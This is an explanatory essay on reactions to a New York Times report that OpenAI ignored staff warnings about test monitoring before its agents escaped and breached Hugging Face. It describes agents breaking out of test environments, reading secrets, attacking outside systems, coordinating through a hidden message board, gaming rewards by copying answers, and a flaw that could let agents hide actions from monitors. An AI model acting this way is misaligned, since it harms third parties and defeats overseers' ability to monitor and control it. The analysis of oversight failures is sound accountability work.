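# Reactions to the New York Times report that OpenAI ignored warnings about the security of its AI testing

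## What the New York Times reported, and the events behind it

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, tests its AI models before releasing them. In July 2026, some models being tested got onto the internet and broke into the computers of a start-up called Hugging Face. On September 29, The New York Times published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), in which Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported that two employees had warned OpenAI's executives months earlier about poor monitoring of its tests, and that the executives had ignored them. The argument over the report is about whether OpenAI listens to warnings from its staff or from outsiders who find security flaws in its systems, whether rushing caused the failures, and whether OpenAI is any worse than its competitors.

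A model is the trained program that produces the answers. An agent is a model set to work on a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser. Developers try agents out in a test environment, a closed computer system meant to keep the agent in, and they use software or people to monitor what the agent does so that someone can stop it. In its first account of the breach, OpenAI (2026) explained that it tests hacking skill with the model's usual refusals reduced and without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, to find out the most a model can do. These tests therefore rely more on the test environment and monitoring for safety.

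### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a large public repository of AI models and datasets. In mid-July it disclosed an intrusion that, it wrote, "was driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Its co-founder Clement Delangue suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). On July 21 OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had launched that month, and on a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in an environment without direct internet access. The models exploited an unknown flaw in a piece of outside software, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

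Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents got out and hundreds joined the attack before OpenAI discovered them on July 20 and moved to shut them down. OpenAI described the damage in a technical report on August 26. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. The research prototype was the main driver of the intrusion. In its August review, OpenAI also conceded that staff had seen signs of trouble weeks beforehand and had not stopped the tests.

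Much of the press, including the Times reporters, wrote that the models "went rogue", meaning that an AI system took a harmful action that nobody had told or allowed it to take. The phrase fits in that sense, since OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the agents "were not instructed to target Hugging Face". Some people disliked the framing from the start, and Combs collected their complaints in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* in the week of the disclosure. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, objected that the press was discussing rogue models and "not what OpenAI just did". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation of technology companies, compared OpenAI to a chemical maker whose product has eaten through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood,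 and said nobody would marvel at the chemical. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and prompted them to attack computer systems inside an environment that turned out not to contain them. The two employees in the Times report had complained about how the company watched its tests, which corresponds to the container in Chaudhry's comparison.

### The disclosures of September 25 to 28

OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in late July, and on August 18 it announced tighter security and closer monitoring for its test environments. Over the following weeks it acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents being tested had acted on the internet without permission. Some incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. But every incident OpenAI had reported dated from July 20 or earlier, as Kahn noted,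 so it was still possible that the August measures had worked.

On September 25, OpenAI published a technical report on an agent that had left its test environment on September 20. The agent was working on an information-search task and should have had no internet access, but it found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI attributed this to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". The known harm was slight, but Kahn concluded that the August measures, then barely a month old, were insufficient.

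The same day, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described two. At the Department of Education, agents found developer keys, which are credentials that let a program draw data from a government system, but they gathered only public information. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, agents found freely available information and, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. The commission's spokesman said the agents had not accessed any nonpublic information, and the department said it had found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases.

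Transluce, an independent firm that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. It also said that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI has not confirmed the attempt on the department's site, and it had not answered Kahn's questions about the exchange when he published. The exchange allegation matters more for judging the August repairs because the alleged attempt came after them. The government incidents happened in the summer, so they are weak evidence about whether the newer safeguards work.

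OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. Micah Carroll, one of its preparedness leads, wrote that "all inference for our most capable models remains stopped" until the company had hardened its systems further. Inference means running a trained model, so by Carroll's account the halt went beyond training. OpenAI said that before restarting it would confirm it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It expected to have to "hit pause" again. That Friday, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the Hugging Face breach "is still the most severe event we've seen", according to AsiaOne's copy of Condon's story.

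On Monday, September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that day. The reason this time was the model's behavior. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement over its predecessor, especially at handling tasks without human help. That ability is risky in a model that does not check back, because the person who gives it a long task has few chances to notice that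 it has strayed.

The cancellation is somewhat at odds with the story that the Times published a day later, since OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about a model and the company canceled a release. But by then OpenAI had been through the breach, two pauses and several weeks of bad publicity, and the emails in the Times report predate all of that.

### Security and safety

Jain is in charge of safety systems, while the Times headline is about security. Security means protecting systems and data from intrusion or escape, and safety means preventing harm from the AI itself.

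Some cases are clearly either security failures or safety problems. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device planted in an executive conference room, a security failure that did not involve AI. According to five people interviewed for Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026), former employees were unsurprised, and some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptiveness, on the other hand, is a safety problem that would exist even on a perfectly secure computer.

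In the Hugging Face breach, the models did something harmful that nobody had asked for, and the test environment failed to contain them. OpenAI's July list of things to strengthen covered both failures: the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend), the cyber protections in place during evaluations, and "monitoring during internal testing". Monitoring applies to both because the person watching a test may be looking for a misbehaving model or a security gap, and often finds them together.

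The difference between security and safety affects how much each piece of evidence in the Times report can show. If OpenAI dismissed an outsider who had found a way to read its staff's messages, that is evidence of poor security, but much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI trains its models well or monitors them closely enough. The Times reporters placed both kinds of evidence under one heading. One of the longest accounts of the article is in Chinese, in which the two are even harder to separate because the everyday word 安全 (*anquan*) means both security and safety.

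### The claims and the evidence for them

The Indian daily Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints the first six paragraphs of the article in English. 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), from the Chinese news portal Phoenix, is much longer. According to its title, OpenAI's leaders chose to disregard staff warnings before its AI went out of control. The account follows those six paragraphs almost sentence by sentence before covering the rest, so it is a fair guide to the substance of the later paragraphs, though not to their English wording.

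The reporters drew on messages they had seen, employees who spoke anonymously, and outsiders who spoke under their own names. This evidence supports some claims better than others.

The best-supported claim is that employees warned executives. Two employees told top executives in emails, which the reporters viewed, that they worried OpenAI's newest models "were not being appropriately monitored during testing". The sentence continues, "to gauge the technology's sophistication and to secure the models", which is ambiguous. Those words may describe the purpose of the tests. Phoenix took them to mean that poor monitoring put at risk OpenAI's ability to judge how advanced its models were and to keep them secure. That reading makes the complaint considerably more serious, because the employees would be saying that the company might not know what its own models could do.

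Later events support the substance of the employees' complaint, however one reads the sentence. In the July 21 statement that disclosed its part in the breach, OpenAI itself named monitoring during internal tests as a weakness. 凤凰网 reported that a review after the September escape found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that had gone undetected at the time. Undetected access is roughly what one would expect if the employees' complaint was sound.

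The sourcing for the executives' reply is less certain. According to the Times, they told the employees that the tests "needed to move forward as quickly as possible" so that OpenAI could release the models on time. In the English text, this sentence has no attribution of its own. It comes directly after the mention of the messages, and the Times then refers to "exchanges" between employees and executives, which suggests that the reporters also saw the reply in writing, though the Times does not quite say so. The sentence could also rest on the employees' recollection, and a paraphrase from memory can easily make a reply sound blunter than it was. It is a pity that the Times did not quote the executives' own words, because this sentence is most of the evidence that OpenAI put its release dates ahead of caution.

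The article attributes the claim that no new security protocols followed only to the workers, who "were not authorized to speak publicly". They appear to be the two people who wrote the emails. If so, they know firsthand what they asked for, but they are also parties to the dispute, and employees outside the security team may not hear of every change it makes. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, answered in general terms that the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for raising one.

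After describing the warning, the New York Times reported that the models "later broke out of their testing environments" and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Nobody disputes the breakout. The order of the sentences suggests that better monitoring would have prevented it. That may well be true, but the messages described in the article could not establish it, and monitoring would have helped only if someone had acted on what it found.

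The article also described what the reporters called a pattern in which OpenAI "did not prioritize security". The two employees said that staff had spent months raising concerns about how models were tested, including inadequate monitoring. The reporters also saw messages in which employees asked whether the software that OpenAI used to manage its daily security work had vulnerabilities. The two employees said that each time, the company either ignored the question or acted too slowly. They expected more problems to come out, because OpenAI was still reviewing what its new models had done during tests, and hackers were still warning it about flaws that it had not yet fixed.

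The rest of the support comes from outside OpenAI, chiefly from independent researchers who said the company had at first disregarded their reports of flaws that exposed staff communications, internal code and users' chats. Two of them, Mohan Pedhapati of the security firm Hacktron and Patrick Wardle of the non-profit Objective-See Foundation, spoke under their own names about their dealings with the company. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security firm Abundant Security, said more generally that OpenAI's security looked like what he would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast over four years and cared more about beating competitors than about protecting its infrastructure. His view is an expert's impression, partly inferred from the company's rapid growth, and is weaker evidence than Pedhapati's and Wardle's first-hand accounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI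 employee who now leads the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, also criticised the company under his own name.

This is a respectable amount of testimony from people who seem to have had no connection with one another, and "pattern" seems a fair word for several such similar complaints. But people with an unhappy experience have more reason to talk to a reporter, and the article doesn't give the number of warnings OpenAI received over the same months or the number it acted on, so readers can't tell how often warnings were ignored.

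Employees also said that many day-to-day security decisions fall to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, while Altman is not deeply involved. The New York Times cited no document for this. The employees' account is compatible with the formal arrangement OpenAI described in July, under which the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the breach and received regular briefings on the new controls. A board committee can supervise an investigation without taking part in daily decisions about whether to let a test continue.

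The Times reported that, without instruction, OpenAI's systems had broken into organisations or tried to in about a dozen incidents, including some involving US government websites, and had also concealed errors, made up data and moved files onto the open internet without permission. The reporters wrote that OpenAI had the most known cases of such worrying behaviour, though Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed escapes. Kahn's figure of dozens of incidents probably does not contradict the Times count, since he was counting unauthorised actions of every sort and the Times reporters were counting intrusions and attempts at them. The reporters also mentioned a study of the Hugging Face breach that a group of engineers and researchers had published independently on September 25. It added that OpenAI's agents had tried to send messages to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and had used other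 AI models to get past websites' defences against bots.

### What the article leaves open

The New York Times dated the emails only to "months before" the models went rogue. Counting back from the July breach, that means the spring of 2026 or earlier. The date matters because setting aside a forecast to keep a schedule is a different mistake from setting aside a warning after the first incidents are on record. A warning sent in the winter would have been a forecast, but one sent at the end of May would have reached the executives about when an internal team first saw agents getting onto the internet without permission. According to Axios, OpenAI's August review places that discovery roughly a month before an alert on June 27.

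They also did not say which models or tests the emails concerned. The executives' reply was about releasing models on time, which does not fit the research prototype that was the main driver of the intrusion, since OpenAI says it was never going to be released. The reply could fit GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the breach and came out that same month. If the emails were about testing Sol, the ignored warning is fairly directly connected to the attack on Hugging Face. If they were about an earlier model, the warning and the breach are connected only by the way OpenAI ran its tests, and the case against the executives becomes a case about the company's habits.

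The New York Times identifies the executives only as "top executives". Its article mentions Brockman and Stuckey but does not connect either man to the reply or say that either received the emails. It also gives no indication that the Safety and Security Committee ever saw the emails.

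## OpenAI's answer

OpenAI could fill most of these gaps from its own email archive, but so far it has not. Pusateri replied for the company in the article. He pointed to its internal channels and said that it took every concern seriously, was committed to safety, and acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers brought to it. He also said that OpenAI kept improving its practices as its models became more capable, but recognised that it needed to move faster. He said it had slowed some of its AI development and was making changes to strengthen security in research and testing.

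Two Chinese accounts report OpenAI's statement at length and agree closely. One is by 凤凰网, and the other is *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, by 杨 (2026) on the technology site DoNews. They differ slightly on the statement's one admission, which is that OpenAI needs to act faster in 凤凰网's version and to improve faster in 杨's. Neither connects the admission to the two employees.

Pusateri did not deny the central points of the Times report: that the emails existed, that executives gave the reply it described, and that no new protocols followed. His statement that the company takes every concern seriously contradicts the word "ignored" but does not address any particular concern.

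OpenAI may have an ordinary legal reason for its silence. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company over the Hugging Face breach, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents. A company in that position has good reason not to discuss internal emails with a newspaper, whether or not they are damaging. The silence is therefore weak evidence that the Times has the story right. The fact that the reporters viewed the messages is much better evidence.

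Set against the article's main claims, OpenAI's statements before and after September 29 come out as follows.

| Claim in the Times report | What OpenAI has said | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two employees emailed top executives about poor monitoring of tests | Staff have internal channels; nothing about these emails | Unanswered |
| Executives replied that tests had to move quickly so that models came out on time | Nothing | Unanswered |
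| No new security protocols followed | Nothing about the months before the breach | Unanswered |
| Monitoring of tests was inadequate | Monitoring was a weakness, with gaps in coverage | Conceded before the report |
| Models broke out and attacked Hugging Face | The same, since July 21 | Conceded before the report |
| OpenAI at first disregarded outsiders' reports of flaws | It acts immediately on such reports | Disputed in general terms |
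| OpenAI did not prioritise security | It takes every concern seriously but must move faster | Disputed, with a partial concession |

Altman, Brockman and Stuckey appear not to have commented publicly on the report. Before it came out, Stuckey had apologised to the Hacktron researchers for his first reaction to their findings. OpenAI's next security post, listed on its *Security* page for September 30, was about a campaign of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another.

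### What OpenAI conceded in August

A month before the article appeared, OpenAI had largely come to agree with the two employees about whether it had monitored its tests properly. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its statement of August 18, described the earlier monitoring. OpenAI had concentrated on its own staff's use of its best models and on its most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It considered these the riskiest activities because they could combine a capable model with tools and access to sensitive systems. It had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools.

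Eight days later, in its August review, OpenAI described its earlier monitoring coverage more narrowly. It wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, had focused on internal coding "rather than research workloads". The two accounts may be reconcilable, but in both, tests like the one that led to Hugging Face were outside the main monitoring effort.

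This is close to what the employees reportedly wrote, and may be nearly all of it. The Times report includes an ambiguous phrase about gauging the technology and securing the models. 杨 reads it as a description of what the tests were for, while 凤凰网 reads it as part of the complaint. If 杨 is right, the employees were complaining only about monitoring, and OpenAI has since agreed with them on that point.

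OpenAI's defence is that it misjudged a threat. Some training and testing tasks needed web pages or software packages, so the company built an environment with a few controlled connections instead of sealing it off. OpenAI wrote that the rules reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its current system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. A company that cannot monitor everything will choose what it thinks is most dangerous, and before the spring of 2026 it was not obviously foolish to think that a model in a closed test was less dangerous than one with access to the company's own code.

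The emails weaken this defence. If two employees told executives months before the breach that testing needed closer monitoring, then at least some people at OpenAI understood the threat better at the time, and the executives had heard from them. OpenAI would then need to explain why it preferred the other view, and the phrase "as quickly as possible" does little to explain that.

The August review also contains some points in the company's favour. The activity did not affect customers' data or OpenAI's products. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, connected it with Hugging Face on July 20, told Hugging Face the same day and informed the public a day later. OpenAI responded quickly once it detected the activity, but the agents had got into Hugging Face's systems about a week earlier.

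The same document is more critical of the company's conduct in the weeks before. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory, a third-party service that supplied software packages to the test environment. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

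The agents had been leaving one another notes on the same service, which they used as a message board. An internal team had seen an agent doing this in late May, and responders had traced an alert to the board on June 27. Yet OpenAI wrote that in early July the board's existence was not apparent to the "leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Pusateri's internal channels evidently did not get this information to the leaders who needed it. The Times describes something worse, that executives received a warning and rejected it. OpenAI has admitted that information was not passed on, but has not said whether its executives refused to act on information they had.

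The company also found fault with its training. Sabin highlighted a finding that agents in one run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that OpenAI's system had sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded. That gives some support to Kokotajlo's charge in the Times article that careless training was part of the problem.

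The review was mostly technical and did not address the conduct of staff and managers. OpenAI wrote that it was "separately continuing to review" how it responds to such incidents, and that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What OpenAI did before the report appeared

Most of the steps OpenAI can cite came before September 29, so they cannot be a response to the article, but they are relevant to Pusateri's claim that the company had slowed down.

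Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. That summer's two-week training pause applied to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. On August 18 the company's largest planned run was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

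OpenAI gave two reasons for the slowdown. One was the breach, and the other was evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reached that view on August 7. Some of the slowdown might therefore have happened even if no agent had escaped.

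OpenAI also made monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything worrying to stronger automated investigators. When the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

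The 30-minute rule seems the most significant of the August changes. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert and people investigated it, but the on-call staff advised that the test need not stop. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop a test. OpenAI says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made once it knew what to look for, and a page helps only if the people who receive it act on it. The September escape reflects badly on the new network controls. It was less clearly a failure of monitoring, since OpenAI says it contained the incident.

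OpenAI also brought in outsiders. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the key findings of the August review. Two non-profits, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, worked with OpenAI to assess how the models had behaved. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the OpenAI post that accompanied the review, linked to METR's report next to the company's own. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI disclosed more than the law required, and its disclosures gave critics much of their material. But the outsiders examined the models' behaviour, and an assessment of that kind would not normally turn up an email to an executive.

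Reuters, rather than OpenAI, reported the company's largest commitment of staff to security. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), AsiaOne's copy of the November Reuters story, says that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. In August, it says, he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. Two unnamed people told Reuters about the initiative, but only one gave the figure of a quarter. If the figure is right, OpenAI made a serious sacrifice, since those engineers would otherwise have been working on its products and services. It would also suggest that the company thought its security was well short of what it needed, which is roughly what the employees in the Times report had been saying.

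The September training pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also came before the article, the pause by four days and the cancellation by one. Both are good evidence that OpenAI is now willing to delay its models, but much weaker evidence of how its executives weighed a warning before July, when no breach had yet embarrassed them.

### How the pause ended

OpenAI restarted training on October 1, six days after it had made the pause public and two days after the Times report, and announced the restart on October 23. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a short Reuters item, reports that the company resumed both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models. It dates the agent's escape to September 2, while earlier accounts gave September 20, so it is hard to tell how long the pause lasted.

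According to its October account, OpenAI met the two conditions it had set by closing the gap and doing more red-teaming. It had added controls between its research environment and the internet in August, and it then barred internet access from frontier training altogether. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI's October 23 post, calls this "building an offline world". The agents in May and July had got out through services that OpenAI provided for legitimate purposes, and an offline environment has fewer such services to abuse.

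For the red-teaming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. According to the October post, the agents' discoveries included ways to escape hardened virtual machines (simulated computers built to confine whatever runs inside them), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The models had used much the same methods in July. It is better that OpenAI found these flaws in an exercise than on another company's servers, but it is not very reassuring that the redesigned environment still had them.

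BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), also a Reuters story, reports that the exercise exposed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

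Outside confirmation of this is limited. OpenAI designed the red-teaming, used its own models for it and judged the results. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its "production safeguards", but they had not verified the fixes. The wording also leaves open whether OpenAI patched vulnerabilities that affect anything else. The vulnerability that could have let agents avoid monitoring is in one way more troubling than the gaps that OpenAI admitted in August, because extending a monitor to more tests does not help much if the model can hide from it.

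OpenAI has continued the review of its models' past activity that it began because of the Hugging Face breach. By October 23, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. It had set its conditions for restarting four days before the Times published its report. No public evidence connects the October measures to the article.

### The November statements

Two later steps address the article's complaints about outside researchers more directly. On November 2 OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, will work alongside OpenAI's own teams and use its models to look for weaknesses in its defences. OpenAI also improved its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The top reward for exceptional critical flaws rose to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises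 Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026). Larger rewards should attract more reports, but they do not ensure that anyone reads them promptly. Wardle had complained to the Times about delay as well as the size of his reward.

The same week, Reuters asked OpenAI about employees who had raised security concerns over several years and believed that management had not acted. Spokeswoman Elana Widmann replied that OpenAI is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. Recent actions, she said, "show that programme doing its job: identifying risks and responding decisively". She was presumably referring to the October arrest of an OpenAI engineer by federal agents over the recording device in the conference room. Catching a suspected spy is a success for a security team, but her reply did not address Reuters' question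 about what management did when its own employees complained.

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices had told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository does not contain all of its code, or the model weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Reuters' sources and the company could both be right, since the shared repository could hold most of the code while much of the most sensitive work is kept elsewhere. But the reply shows that OpenAI will correct a specific claim about its security when it has a correction to make, which makes its silence about the emails slightly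 more significant, even allowing for the subpoena.

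## What former employees and AI safety researchers said

The critics who responded to the Times report accepted its account of the emails, which was reasonable because OpenAI had not disputed it, but they disagreed about what it meant. Others, such as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, only reposted the article, which does not show what they thought of it.

### Brundage and how often warnings come before accidents

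Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, responded that after any AI incident, people should assume, unless they learn otherwise, that someone inside the company had warned of the danger and been ignored.

This is plausible because AI companies employ many people to look for problems, so a serious accident is unlikely to surprise all of them. Similarly, the night before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets argued against launching in such cold weather.

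But if Brundage is right, the warning is weaker evidence that OpenAI is unusually careless than it first appears. Suppose that after an accident, investigators would find an ignored warning in the emails of nine out of ten careless companies and eight out of ten careful ones. These figures are invented, but when the two rates are this close, finding a warning hardly helps to distinguish a careless company from a careful one. Careful companies also receive more warnings than they can act on, and nobody goes through the emails of a company that has had no accident.

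They are more damning as evidence about the executives' judgement. If warnings usually come before accidents, people who run AI companies ought to know that and have less excuse for dismissing one.

The executives' reply is better evidence of how careful OpenAI is than the warning itself. A careful executive might investigate a complaint about monitoring and conclude that the monitoring was good enough. But the reply the Times reported was about the release schedule, which is no reason to think the monitoring was adequate. A careful company would be much less likely than a careless one to give that answer. However, the Times only paraphrased the reply, so it is limited evidence.

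David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, said he was unsurprised. His reaction suggests the report fits what he, a well-informed critic, already believed about OpenAI, but it doesn't add evidence that the report is correct.

### Kokotajlo on security and training

Daniel Kokotajlo's criticism appeared in the Times article, so he was commenting on OpenAI's conduct, not on the article. He was the only one of these critics to offer much of an explanation for the breach. In 凤凰网's translation, he said the problem was in a sense specific to OpenAI, because its security seemed very bad and its careless training had given the models a tendency to act this way. He added that other AI companies were not much better.

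Bad security and careless training need different fixes. A company can fix poor security by building a better test environment, but if it has also trained its models to look for ways around obstacles, they will keep looking for gaps in the new one. OpenAI's August admission about its rewards and the September escape are both consistent with that kind of training.

Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, so he did not see the 2026 tests himself. His remark about other companies also complicates the case against OpenAI's executives. If rival companies are nearly as careless, replacing the executives might not help much, because their successors would probably come from the same industry and face the same competition.

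### Marcus and the Ford Pinto

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, did want them replaced. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, published the same day as the Times report, Marcus (2026) called the affair "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about". He expected OpenAI's board to do nothing, and wrote that if so, it should be liable for letting the mess continue. He also called for serious regulation. He predicted that if anyone sued OpenAI over harm done by its agents, the Times headline would be "Exhibit One" and the punitive damages would be high. He compared the case to the Ford Pinto scandal.

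Four days earlier, in *OpenAI’s security fiasco explodes*, Marcus (2026) had already accused the company of being slow to disclose and of using euphemisms, such as "interactions" for attacks. The Times report added a claim about what executives had been told before the breach, and the Pinto comparison depends on that claim.

The Ford Pinto, a small car sold in the 1970s, had a fuel tank behind the rear axle that could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. There was evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the tank was vulnerable, could have made it safer at small cost, and decided to sell the car as it was.

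To make the same case against OpenAI, a plaintiff would first have to show that executives knew about this particular danger. Ford had crash-test results, but the two employees' emails, as far as the Times described them, warned that OpenAI was not watching its tests properly, not that the models might break into another company. The comparison is close if the emails mentioned models trying to escape, but fairly loose if they only asked for better monitoring.

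Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported from OpenAI's August review that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. A plaintiff would have to show that executives received this information, but OpenAI says some of it did not reach even the leaders in charge of incident response. The July 7 restart may be more useful to a plaintiff, because responders knew by then that agents had taken control of the software service. A court would want to know who approved the restart and what that person had been told.

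The plaintiff would also have to show that the executives had a practical remedy and consciously rejected it. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it couldn't afford more monitoring, which is expensive, because it now pays for much more of it. It could still argue that the tools weren't ready in the spring. California law generally requires clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, and a company is liable for them only if an officer, director or managing agent was responsible for the misconduct or approved it. The "top executives" seem senior enough, but a court would need to know who they were.

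People burned to death in Ford Pintos, whereas nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face breach. Courts usually expect punitive damages to bear some relation to the actual harm, so Marcus was too confident in predicting a large award. His view that the emails would matter in a lawsuit was more plausible, because they could help a plaintiff answer the obvious defence that nobody at OpenAI foresaw the danger.

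Marcus also went further than the article in two places. He wrote that Altman had probably never told Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, how much warning he had received. The Times did not report that Altman had received any, and employees told its reporters that he was not deeply involved in security. Marcus also criticized the board, but nobody has shown that the directors knew about the emails. In November, five people told Reuters that employees had taken security concerns to the board and top executives, according to AsiaOne. Those concerns were mainly about outsiders stealing OpenAI's technology, so they are only indirect evidence of what the board knew about testing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also raised the roles of the board and the state attorneys general.

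The other overstatement was that the "so-called rogue agents" in fact "do what they are programmed to do". Marcus had objected to similar language in August. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, Marcus (2026) joined the neuroscientist Anil Seth in criticising a podcaster who had described the agents as a series of secret "AI civilizations". Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that testing needed to improve a great deal, but thought the podcaster's language was misleading. Marcus's complaint about the word "rogue" resembles Gebru's in July and is partly fair. But nobody programmed the agents to attack Hugging Face, and careless training and poor containment more accurately describe what OpenAI did wrong.

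### Whether AI companies can govern themselves

Nat Purser, a policy advocate, concluded from the report that self-governance is not viable. One argument for this view is that a company that writes its own safety rules can relax them when they might delay a release. Employees who object can appeal only to the people who set the release date, and the public learns only what the company or a leaker chooses to disclose. A July commentary in Fortune (2026) had already pointed out that the public knew about the breach only because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. No existing policy on the risks of advanced models would have required them to tell even the government.

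*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Karl Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), made a fuller version of the argument on October 12. They wrote that they had worked inside a leading AI laboratory and help whistleblowers in the industry. They were responding to OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers at the start of October, not to the Times report. One of the dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, had been a point of contact for outside evaluators investigating the breach. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

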